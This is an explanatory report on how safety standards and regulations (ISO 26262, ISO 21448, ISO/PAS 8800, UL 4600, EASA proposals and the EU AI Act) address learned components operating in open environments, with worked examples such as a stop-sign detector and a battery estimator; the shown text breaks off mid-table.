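# Gaps in Safety Frameworks for Open-World Machine Learning, and the Case for a Generalised Development Framework

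## Open-world learned systems and how a safety framework works

A safety framework is a standard, regulation or method that sets out what developers must do and show before a machine counts as acceptably safe. Aviation, railways and road vehicles each have their own. Most of these frameworks were developed for software that engineers specify in full and then write line by line. Cars, drones, medical devices and factory robots increasingly depend on software that learns its behaviour from examples and then operates in surroundings where nobody can list in advance everything it will encounter. Standards committees are still working out how much of the older frameworks applies to such machines.

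Two separate properties cause the difficulty. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training data rather than written rules. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody directly defines such a component's objectives, because developers train it on examples of a task. An open world, which engineers also call an "open context", is an operating environment where nobody can list every possible situation before the system goes into use. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) attribute this openness to surroundings that are complex at any given moment and keep changing.

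Operating without a human at the controls is different from operating in an open world. Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway run without human control and have a good safety record, but the railway has protections that an ordinary street lacks. McDermid and colleagues note that physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the other traffic.

### A closed case and an open one

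An electric car has to estimate how much charge remains in its battery. This is hard because a battery behaves nonlinearly and its behaviour changes with temperature, age and rate of discharge. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, studied a neural network that makes this estimate from voltage, current and temperature. The software scales each signal to a number between 0 and 1, and the network turns 300 successive readings into one estimate. A bad estimate can cause the car to overcharge the battery, which heats it and in extreme cases sets off thermal runaway, a self-sustaining overheating.

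Few learned components operate in a more closed world than this one. Engineers know which quantities matter and what values they can take, so they can guard the network with a simple, conventional program that reads voltage and temperature and blocks the network's output before thermal runaway can start. Skoglund and colleagues judge that two road-vehicle standards suffice for a component like this, which uses no camera, lidar or radar. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for AI in vehicles.

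Even this system is only partly closed. The same team held single bits of the input data at 0 or 1 and compared the estimates with those from the unaltered data. With bits stuck at 0, the temperature data changed the most, yet the estimates changed the least, so nobody could have predicted the damage from the inputs alone. The training data came from only six discharge cycles, and no dataset can guarantee good behaviour under conditions it does not cover.

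The open-world example is a car that uses a camera to detect stop signs. Hawkins (2025) works through it for BSI, the British standards body, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Software first evens out the light in each camera frame and removes noise, and it may reject a frame that is too dark. A learned detector then draws a box around each object and labels it. The results update a database of nearby objects, which separate decision software uses to steer and brake.

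Such a detector can fail in three ways that matter. It can miss a stop sign, so that the car drives on. It can report a sign where there is only a tree or an advertising board, and a car that brakes for no reason invites a collision from behind. Or it can put a real sign in the wrong place, so that a car staying on the motorway brakes for a sign meant for the exit. (Hawkins goes on to turn each failure into a numerical requirement.)

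The camera is the harder case mainly because engineers can't write down everything a frame might show. The amount of data is not the main difficulty, since every frame has a known size and resolution once they have chosen the camera. Hawkins handles the variety of possible scenes with an operational design domain (ODD), a statement of the conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which a system's designers intend it to work. Because the streets are so complex, the engineers in this example add detail to the ODD as they learn which features of the surroundings affect the detector.

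A system with a short list of inputs still operates in an open world if the list omits anything that bears on harm. The AI Clinician, which Burton and colleagues examine, recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It uses 48 variables from the patient's electronic record to sort each patient into one of 750 states. But the record omits some of the fluid that a body gains or loses, so the system may recommend more fluid when any doctor at the bedside could tell that the patient already has too much.

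### Hazard, risk and two kinds of uncertainty

A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident, such as a car's brakes releasing when they should not. Software contributes to hazards only through what it controls or monitors. Risk combines the severity and likelihood of harm, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines it as the expected value of the cost. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have taken all their measures to reduce it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the residual risk is acceptable for a stated use and environment.

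Estimates of risk are only as good as the knowledge behind them, and engineers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the inherent randomness of the physical world, and epistemic uncertainty as the inadequacy of the models that people or machines use to interpret it. For the stop-sign detector, random noise in the camera sensor is aleatoric. Engineers can measure this noise, but more measurement won't remove it. If the training images include no signs half covered in snow, the resulting uncertainty is epistemic, and engineers could reduce it by collecting such images if they thought of it. Where nobody has thought of it, Burton and McDermid call the uncertainty ontological, the "unknown unknowns", and add that only measures from outside the system can resolve it.

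The usual way of training a model does little about ignorance. Take m examples, each with an input x and its correct answer y. Training searches for a model h that makes the average error on them small:

R(h) = (1/m) × [ L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ) ]

Here L measures how far the model's answer lies from the correct one. Varshney and Alemzadeh find several problems with this as a way to achieve safety. The examples may come from different conditions than those the machine will encounter. Even if the conditions match, there may be no examples of rare situations, and there the model's answer rests on assumptions built into its design. A good average also describes performance over very many cases, while a particular machine encounters a limited number and can perform much worse. Finally, L is an abstract distance, so a missed stop sign counts no more than a missed parking sign unless somebody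 builds the difference in.

More data shrinks the empty regions. Engineers can check how much of the range they have covered in a closed world, as with battery temperature, but they have no complete list to check against in an open one.

### The 4+1 principles

Well before learned detectors became common in cars, safety engineers had a good account of the safety principles any software must satisfy. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), Hawkins, Habli and Kelly distilled four principles, plus one that cuts across the rest ("4+1"), from existing standards and practice in several industries. They regard these as the "immutable core" of any justification that software is safe. Their examples all come from ordinary software.

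Principle 1 is that safety requirements must address the ways software can contribute to the system's hazards. Engineers start from a hazard, treat the software as a black box, and ask which specific software failures could cause it. A useful requirement has to specify the failure to be prevented, because a general demand for correct software isn't enough. For example, some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's bloodstream, had a fault called "key bounce", in which the software registered one keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could get 100.

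Under Principle 2, the intent of the requirements must survive as engineers break them down into detail. The 1993 crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw shows how that intent can be lost. The high-level requirement was that the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, must not deploy in the air. This was sound, but the detailed software requirements had to define "on the ground" through measurable conditions. In simplified form, the spoilers needed either more than 12 tons of weight on each of the two main landing gears or wheels turning faster than 72 knots, while the reversers needed the weight condition. The pilots had banked the aircraft against an expected crosswind, so it touched down on one side, and the runway was so wet that the wheel on the ground slid instead of spinning up. Neither condition was met, so the software held back the spoilers and reversers,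 as specified. The aircraft ran off the runway, and two people died.

Principle 3, the most familiar, is that the software must meet its requirements. This takes requirements precise enough to check, and evidence from testing, review or mathematical proof, usually in combination. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because brief false signals from the touchdown sensors led the software to shut down the descent engines too early. The tests had not adequately covered such signals. Hawkins and colleagues concede that no technique gives complete evidence. Tests leave cases out, and a proof relies on a model of the system that may be inaccurate.

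Software can also do dangerous things that no requirement covers, and Principle 4 obliges developers to find and mitigate them. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth gave its pilots false warnings, and its autopilot made dangerous movements. One of the plane's accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had rightly ignored it since. But restarting the unit erased the record of the fault, so when the backup accelerometer failed too, the software went back to using the broken one. Principle 4 also covers ordinary programming errors. In the first Gulf War, a loss of precision in a number conversion contributed to a Patriot battery missing a Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The standards that Hawkins and colleagues compared discuss Principle 4 less than any other principle.

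The "+1" principle requires enough evidence for the other four that confidence in them matches the software's contribution to the risk. The primary flight computer of the Boeing 777 is the only means of controlling the aircraft, so its makers used triple redundancy and even mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection and fails independently of it, so the software needs less evidence. Standards usually express the required rigour as integrity levels, but they set the levels differently. Aviation standards base them mainly on how severe a failure would be, while ISO 26262 also includes whether the driver could still control the car.

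The five principles don't depend on how the software was made, so they should apply to learned components too. But they all rely on requirements that someone has managed to write down.

### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the functionality that designers intend and the functionality that they manage to specify. For example, any adult understands the instruction "recognise a pedestrian", but it is hard to write as a rule. Defining a pedestrian as an upright human figure on or near the road excludes a man in a wheelchair and a worker crouching over a manhole. A definition loose enough to include them may also include the life-size figure on a bus-stop poster. Each repair brings new exceptions, which come from a street environment that nobody controls.

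Developers can collect thousands of pictures of pedestrians instead of writing a rule for recognising them, but Burton and colleagues argue that this does not remove the difficulty. In their illustration, a model gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame contains a pedestrian. In the next frame, which a human could not tell from the first, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a person and 67% of being a road sign. Developers who have not specified the behaviour must instead demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches what they intended. To test that, they need some statement of the intent, which they lacked in the first place.

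The gap widens as the environment and the system itself become more complex and unpredictable, and as decisions pass from people to the machine. While a human drives, a vague specification does little damage, because the driver fills in what it omits.

Conventional systems have semantic gaps too. Warsaw involved one between "on the ground" and a pair of sensor conditions, and Burton and colleagues accept that all complex systems have the problem to some extent. But engineers could do more about the gap at Warsaw, because investigators could identify the two conditions and say what was wrong with them. A trained network has no corresponding line to inspect, and the term it has to capture is much looser than "on the ground".

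Developers can narrow the gap by confining the car to certain stretches of highway or a well-mapped district, or by keeping a human driver on watch, but both approaches give up some of the automation they set out to achieve. They can also give the learned component a small job and check it against other sensors, which adds parts and cost. Burton and colleagues describe all three approaches in their account of the car industry.

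### The working parts of a framework

Safety frameworks use different terms, but six parts recur: hazard analysis, a description of the domain, requirements and data, testing, monitoring, and a safety case with rules for change. Engineers work through these parts repeatedly and do not always start with the same one. McDermid and colleagues start with the operating context, because the same humanoid robot poses different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory.

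Hazard analysis identifies what harm the whole machine could do and how each component could contribute. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) leaves this step to the standards for the vehicle as a whole. The domain description, which for a car is its operational design domain (ODD), sets the conditions that the rest of the work must cover. Developers then turn the hazards into checkable requirements. For a learned component, these requirements also cover the training data, and ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis and design to maintenance.

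Testing gathers evidence that the machine meets those demands. An open world complicates testing, so ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, has one clause on evaluating known scenarios and another on evaluating unknown ones. To cover what testing cannot, a runtime monitor checks the system during use and starts a safe response when the system crosses a limit, as the guard around the battery estimator does.

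The safety case organises the evidence into an argument that the system is safe. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, propose the 4+1 principles as a basis for the software part of that argument. The argument is especially important for AI in vehicles, because ISO considers the applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving for detailed requirements on process or product, and concentrates on helping each project build its own case. Because streets change and developers retrain their models after launch, the specification also includes periodic re-evaluation of the argument and, after retraining, new validation and approval.

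## Which application areas the frameworks cover

Each standard has a scope clause, which states the products and hazards it applies to. A developer also needs to know whether a framework is legally binding and whether it is finished.

Only legislation binds developers directly. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires them. ISO's documents differ in authority. An International Standard has passed through the full series of drafts and votes. ISO issues a technical specification (TS) or a publicly available specification (PAS) sooner, while a subject is still developing. It must convert or withdraw a PAS within six years. A technical report (TR) gives information and sets no requirements.

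### Road vehicles

Road vehicles have the largest set of documents. ISO 26262 applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. The scope clause in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, a draft for the third edition, also excludes one-off systems in special vehicles, such as controls for drivers with disabilities. It limits the standard to hazards caused by malfunctions and excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system performs when nothing is broken. This is a large exclusion for learned components, since a neural network that processes camera images can miss a stop sign when nothing has malfunctioned.

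The current edition dates from 2018. The draft that covers production and operation is still at an early stage of ISO's process, the close of comments on a working draft. In *Automotive Standards Update*, the consultancy Omnex expects the new edition in the second quarter of 2028 and lists validating machine learning among the gaps the committees still have to address.

ISO 21448 applies to the same kinds of vehicle but covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without a fault. It is for functions that use complex sensors and algorithms to understand the surroundings, from emergency braking to full automation. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) examined how nine standards, reports and laws address five weaknesses of neural networks: poor performance on unfamiliar data, heavy computing needs, opacity, implausible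 outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. They found that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 mentions neural networks explicitly. ISO 26262 addresses none of the five weaknesses, while ISO 21448 addresses some because it covers the shortcomings of sensors and algorithms.

According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 covers both the malfunctioning and the insufficient performance of AI in road vehicles, through all phases of development and deployment. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (November 2024) judged that the car industry's AI safety standards lagged behind general AI standards in their attention to data and the life cycle. That criticism is now partly out of date, because ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO was then preparing for publication, has a full clause on data and a reference life cycle for AI safety.

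Two more documents deal with automated driving as a whole. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and validating vehicles that drive themselves under stated conditions (Levels 3 and 4 on the industry's scale of automation). UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, sets out what their safety cases should contain. Pavlitska and colleagues found that UL 4600 addresses all five weaknesses of neural networks. Its third edition added autonomous trucks in 2023, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites that edition as a good example of how to build safety cases.

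### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA presents them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rules would apply to supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with correct answers, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled examples. They are also limited to AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). EASA left generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for later.

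The first proposal therefore does not cover an aircraft that flies itself unsupervised. EASA has begun to address such systems in a separate concept paper, and it released the latest issue for comment in June 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and Level 3, EASA's category for advanced automation. The concept paper is guidance, but EASA based its rulemaking on the previous issue.

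The proposed rules are not close to taking effect. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including the rules for drones, air taxis, air traffic management, aerodromes and ground handling.

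The aviation industry is writing its own standard in parallel, for aeronautical systems that use machine learning in the air and on the ground. EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE calls it ARP6983. The project page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. In 2020, the working group published a statement of its concerns about existing standards, so the new standard will have taken at least six years. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

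### Documents for any sector

Safety engineers distinguish "horizontal" standards, which cover a technology across industries, from "vertical" standards, which cover a single industry. The National Academies explain that both exist because risk often depends on the application and the environment in which people use it. IEC 61508 is the main horizontal standard for electronic safety systems.

The cross-sector documents on AI in safety functions are at an earlier stage than those for cars. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) applies to any sector, but developers cannot be held to it because it is a technical report. A technical specification, TS 22440, is in preparation. Its third part, which gives examples of application, is a committee draft, and the comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed on 11 April 2026.

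| Framework | Scope | Learned components | Legal force | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronic faults in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds | No specific rules | Voluntary standard | Published 2018; third edition in working draft |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault in the same vehicles | Covers some weaknesses, without naming neural networks | Voluntary standard | Published 2022; revision under way |
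| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Main subject | Voluntary specification | Published 2024 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 | Part of the whole driving system | Voluntary specification | Published 2025 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, chiefly road vehicles | Addressed explicitly | Voluntary US standard | Third edition, 2023 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Civil aviation in the EU | Supervised and unsupervised learning, Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed regulatory material | Comments closed; second proposal to follow |
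| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aeronautical systems, in the air and on the ground | Main subject; reinforcement learning under separate study | Voluntary standard | Draft |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Any sector | AI in safety-related systems | Information only | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Any sector | AI in safety-related systems | Voluntary specification | Part 3 in committee draft |

### How the EU AI Act treats products

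The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers all sectors but treats lifts and cars very differently. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in the Act's first annex, and if that product must also be checked by an independent body before sale. The current list, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, has two sections. Section A contains 11 laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. For these products, developers must meet the Act's own requirements, which include risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

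The nine laws in Section B cover cars and trucks, motorcycles, farm and forestry vehicles, marine equipment, railways, machinery and two areas of civil aviation. Very little of the Act applies directly to these products. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the parts that apply are mainly the classification rule, an article on testing in real-world conditions, and a group of final articles that mostly amend the sector laws.

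Those amendments oblige the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for vehicles, ships or trains that use AI as a safety component (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER XIII*). A car maker therefore has no duty under the Act itself to show that its pedestrian detector learned from suitable data, and would have one only once the Commission added that requirement to the rules for approving vehicles. Automated cars also face approval rules from the UN and China. According to the Act's preamble, this arrangement is meant to respect the technical features of each sector and avoid interfering with the authorities that already approve its products.

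The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's third annex, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the first annex. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. (A developer who follows a harmonised standard gets a legal presumption of having met the matching requirements.)

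Medical device developers must comply from August 2028, although a model already on sale may stay on the market until its design changes significantly. Car and aircraft developers have no compliance date. The Commission has had to take the requirements into account since 27 July 2026, but the Act sets no deadline for turning them into vehicle or aviation rules.

Machinery has a firmer arrangement than the rest of Section B. The European Union moved it from Section A to Section B in 2026 to prevent overlap between the Act and the new Machinery Regulation. In exchange, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. The commentary in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as "relocated" rather than dropped. That may be right, but EUROGIP, a French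 body that follows occupational risks in Europe, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the actual effect will depend on what the Commission writes. It adds that no harmonised machinery standards on AI were available in August 2026.

The first annex lists the main aviation law only for the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft. The duty to take the Act's requirements into account applies more widely, and the Omnibus added it to seven more articles of that law. EASA's proposal is the most developed example of a sector regulator turning the Act's requirements into its own rules.

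### Medical devices, machines, trains, ships and robots

| Sector | How the AI Act's high-risk requirements reach it | Rules or guidance specific to learned components |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Commission must consider them in new vehicle rules | Published, but voluntary |
| Aircraft and drones | Commission must consider them in new aviation rules | In draft |
| Medical devices | Directly, from 2 August 2028 | Published guidance in the US; EU requirements to follow |
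| Machinery, including industrial robots | Through the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 | EU requirements to follow; no harmonised standards yet |
| Railways | Commission must consider them in new rail rules | General rules in EU product law |
| Ships' equipment | Commission must consider them in new technical specifications | General rules in EU product law |
| Farm and forestry vehicles | Commission must consider them in new vehicle rules | General rules in EU product law |
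| Household and humanoid robots | Depends on which product law applies | No EU product law of their own |

Medical devices, like cars and aircraft, have guidance specific to learned components. The US Food and Drug Administration has published guidance on AI-enabled devices, including how a manufacturer can get planned changes to a model authorised in advance. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use.

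Machinery is in between. The general safety requirements already apply to vision systems that detect people near a machine and to automatic anti-collision devices, and the AI-specific requirements have a deadline. Railways, ships' equipment and farm vehicles have general product laws and the Commission's open-ended duty. These sectors also have their own engineering standards, which may go further than the product laws.

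Every sector here has some rules, but household and humanoid robots come closest to having none, because no law in the first annex is specifically about them. Depending on its design and purpose, such a robot could count as machinery, a toy or radio equipment, and that classification would affect how the AI requirements apply. Under the Omnibus, an independent check required only because a product's radio might interfere with other equipment no longer makes the product's AI high-risk, so having Wi-Fi alone doesn't make a home robot high-risk.

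The Omnibus also excludes AI that serves only convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, but this exclusion does not apply where a failure would endanger people. A robot's navigation software might look like a convenience feature. If an error could send a heavy robot into a child, the software is a safety component all the same. (There are also voluntary standards for robots, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots.)

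### Learning during use

Most of these frameworks assume that a machine changes in distinct steps, with engineers checking each new version. Under ISO 26262, engineers who alter an existing system tailor the safety life cycle to the change, and under ISO/PAS 8800, a retrained model needs fresh approval. In aviation, the work on ED-324 concerns models that finish training before they enter service.

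EU law is more open to machines that keep learning. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A provider can let a high-risk system keep learning without a fresh assessment if the first assessment covered the changes in advance. The Omnibus lists the technologies that independent assessors can apply to check, and the list has a separate category for AI systems that learn from their environment.

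The National Academies argue that a system in an open world will meet new things even inside its intended domain, such as an unfamiliar type of vehicle, and must adapt continually. In the process they describe, engineers collect data on the new vehicle type, retrain the perception system, modify the control system and verify the result, so the car doesn't have to retrain itself on the road. Frameworks built around successive versions can accommodate this process, at least if new versions come quickly enough.

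### What coverage depends on

How the frameworks cover a machine-learning component depends mostly on the sector where it is used. For example, nearly the same neural network could detect people in camera images in a car, a warehouse truck and a surgical robot. For the car, its developers can use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification written for this kind of component. For the warehouse truck, they have the general machinery requirements but must wait for the AI-specific ones. For the surgical robot, the AI Act's requirements will apply to them directly.

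The openness of the environment is a much poorer guide to whether the AI Act's requirements apply directly. The Act applies them directly to high-risk AI in lifts, which move in a shaft between known floors, but leaves cars, which meet whatever is on the street, to sector rules. The division is based on the form of the legislation. According to the heading of Section A, its laws all follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product legislation. Machinery changed sections in July 2026, although factory robots and their surroundings were the same as the month before.

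The clearest case of openness affecting coverage is in the car industry, where one standard's scope depends partly on how a function deals with the outside world. The battery estimator and the stop-sign detector described earlier both fall under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, but only the detector also needs ISO 21448, because it has to interpret the car's surroundings.

Coverage also depends on the kind of model, most clearly in aviation, where EASA began with supervised and unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning for later. EASA also addresses AI that assists a pilot before AI that replaces one. This order is sensible because it lets a regulator start with the systems it understands best, but it means that the most autonomous aircraft, which have no pilot to step in when something unforeseen happens, are the last to get rules.

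## Hazards caused by faults

ISO 26262 deals with what happens when a vehicle's electronics or software malfunction. Ward (2024), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, traces malfunctions to either random hardware failures, such as a worn-out memory cell, or systematic defects introduced by engineers, such as a programming error. A systematic defect is present in every car of that model. The standard adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, and the car industry has been developing and using it for about twenty years.

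### Rating a hazardous event

Engineers begin by defining the "item" (the system they will analyse), including its functions and boundaries. This was fairly easy when an item was a braking or steering system with its own electronics. Ward points out that newer cars run many functions on a few central computers, which makes it harder to say where one item ends and the next begins.

Suppose the item is a function that stops the car at stop signs, including the camera, the learned detector, the computer and the link to the brakes. The engineers ask how it could malfunction and in which driving situations that would be dangerous. A hazard combined with a driving situation is a hazardous event. For example, a fault makes the system miss a stop sign, and the car drives into a junction with crossing traffic. The analysis starts from the vehicle's behaviour, so it doesn't yet matter whether a worn-out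 chip or a programming error caused the malfunction.

The engineers then rate the event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 to S3, and a collision with crossing traffic gets S3 because it can kill. Exposure, from E0 to E4, reflects how often the car is in the situation. It is E4 here because stop signs are part of everyday driving. Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects whether the people involved, in practice mainly the driver, could still avoid the harm. C3 means this would be difficult or impossible.

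A table in Part 3 of the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Some combinations get only "QM", for quality management, which means that ordinary quality control is enough. For events of severity S3, the levels are:

| Exposure | C1 (easily controllable) | C2 (normally controllable) | C3 (difficult or impossible to control) |
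|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

The missed stop sign is rated S3, E4 and C3, so it gets ASIL D. If an attentive driver is watching the road and can easily brake, controllability becomes C1 and the rating drops to ASIL B. It would drop by the same amount without the attentive driver if the worst outcome were moderate injury instead of death.

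### When nobody is driving

A C1 rating depends on the driver paying attention. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) warn in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that people who overestimate an assistance system may stop monitoring it, and that automation can erode the skills they need to take over.

Without a driver, the rating has no basis. According to an SAE paper, *Controllability and Driving Automation*, analysts can either treat the event as uncontrollable, which is the worst case, or rate risk by another method and no longer conform to the standard. The first option leads to strict integrity levels. For example, an empty robotaxi would get ASIL D for the missed stop sign however good its backup systems were.

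*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) proposes supplementing controllability with two measures. One is transferability, the car's ability to switch from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. Ratings range from T0, for a seamless switch to a fully redundant system, to T3, for no usable fallback. Developers would measure transferability by injecting faults and recording how quickly the fallback starts, how often it succeeds and where the car stops.

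Predictability, from P0 to P3, is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate the car's movements in time to respond. Developers would check four things: whether the motion is normal for the situation, whether the car's intention is clear early enough, whether its signals match its motion, and whether it brakes or swerves without a visible reason. The worst of the four results determines the class. The two measures then combine into one controllability score:

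C = min(3, T + Δ)

Here Δ is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A driverless car with a reliable but limited fallback (T1) and doubtful predictability (P2) would score 1 + 1 = 2, which is C2. In the standard's table, the missed stop sign would then be ASIL C instead of D.

But Shinde and colleagues present the score as supplementary evidence that leaves the official rating method unchanged, and they don't propose using it to lower an ASIL. They also want it to "inform" the rating, and it is hard to see how it could do so without sometimes affecting the level. If the score can't affect the level, developers of driverless cars still have to choose between assuming the worst and departing from the standard. The formula is also only illustrative, and Shinde and colleagues leave comparing it with data on real hazardous events to future work.

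The proposal is more immediately useful where it compares the fallback engineers designed with the one the car can achieve in a particular place. A car designed to pull onto the shoulder may have to stop in its lane where the shoulder is blocked. Its transferability drops from T1 to T2 there, and the developers must qualify their claim, test further or exclude such roads. Shinde and colleagues also warn against training a driving model to score well on predictability and then using the same score as evidence of safety, because that evidence would no longer be independent.

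Any fallback needs a trigger. A self-test can catch corrupted memory, but a detector that is working normally and doesn't recognise a sign may give no warning.

### From safety goals to code

For each hazardous event with an ASIL, engineers write a safety goal, a top-level requirement for the vehicle that takes on the event's ASIL. In the example, it could be "the car must not pass a stop sign without stopping", at ASIL D. They refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements. These inherit the goal's ASIL. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, derived safety requirements for a generic lane-centring system, it followed the standard's concept phase, which runs from the item definition to the functional requirements.

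Software development then follows the V-model. Engineers work down the left side of the V from requirements to the software architecture and then to individual units of code, checking each step against the one before. They then work up the right side, testing the units, then the units working together, and finally the complete software.

The ASIL determines how rigorous this work must be. Part 6 of the standard lists techniques and marks each as highly recommended, recommended or neither for each level. For example, graceful degradation, which keeps the most important functions running after a failure, is highly recommended at ASIL C and D. Running independent redundant software in parallel is highly recommended only at D, and at B the standard has no recommendation for or against it. The engineers' judgement about the driver can therefore determine whether the stop-sign function gets a parallel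 backup.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that this approach relies on rigorous development instead of measured error rates. It assumes that enough rigour will reduce the risk from software failures to an acceptable level. This is harder to assume of a learned component, which normally has some error rate even when its developers have done everything right.

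### Which techniques suit a trained model

The 2017 paper by Salay and colleagues is the founding analysis of how machine learning conflicts with ISO 26262. They counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard's first edition, of which 34 apply to individual units of code and the rest to the architecture. They assumed that a learned component would be one unit within a conventionally programmed system, since a single model that does the whole driving task has no separate units to check. They sorted the 34 techniques by whether engineers could use them on such a component.

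| Category | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable | Testing values at the edges of the allowed range | The test ignores how the unit works inside |
| Applicable if adapted | Walk-through, in which colleagues read through the code | People can't follow a neural network's reasoning by reading it |
| Not applicable | Not using one variable name for several things | A trained network has nothing that corresponds to the rule |

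About 40% of the unit-level techniques do not apply, and the rest apply either directly or after adaptation. The share that does not apply stayed about the same when Salay and colleagues counted only the techniques that the standard recommends or highly recommends. Many highly recommended techniques apply directly, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so they help less where the risk is greatest.

The 40% figure probably overstates the problem. For example, a rule about variable names exists to prevent confusion among programmers, which is not a risk with trained weights. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state each technique's purpose, so that developers can achieve it in another way.

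### Why a training set is not a specification

The more serious conflict is with the V-model, which assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour completely and check each refinement against that specification. For a learned component, a training set replaces the specification, but Salay and colleagues argue that it is an inadequate substitute because it is necessarily incomplete.

A specification defines correct behaviour even in untested cases. The rule "close the valve above 100 degrees" covers 137 degrees, whereas 10,000 labelled photographs of stop signs give the right answers only for those photographs. Training does not verify the model, since it only fits the model to the examples. Engineers therefore cannot show that the component will always prevent the hazard they originally identified.

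Parts of the V-model still apply to machine learning. "Identify pedestrians" is an abstract requirement, but engineers can trace it to a hazard. They can also write detailed requirements for the training data and check the data against them. Even a partial specification helps. For example, if it states that no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, the software can reject some false detections.

Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard require conventional programming wherever engineers can fully specify a function, and relax its demand for complete specifications of functions such as perception. They doubt that better training data alone could make the error rate low enough for a high ASIL, so they would also require protection against the remaining errors. One option is to use two pedestrian detectors with different models and training data, and to treat disagreement between them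 as a possible sign of error.

Salay and Czarnecki later estimated how many of the standard's verification and testing methods developers can no longer use. They gave highly recommended methods double weight and calculated the share that remained usable under two conditions.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
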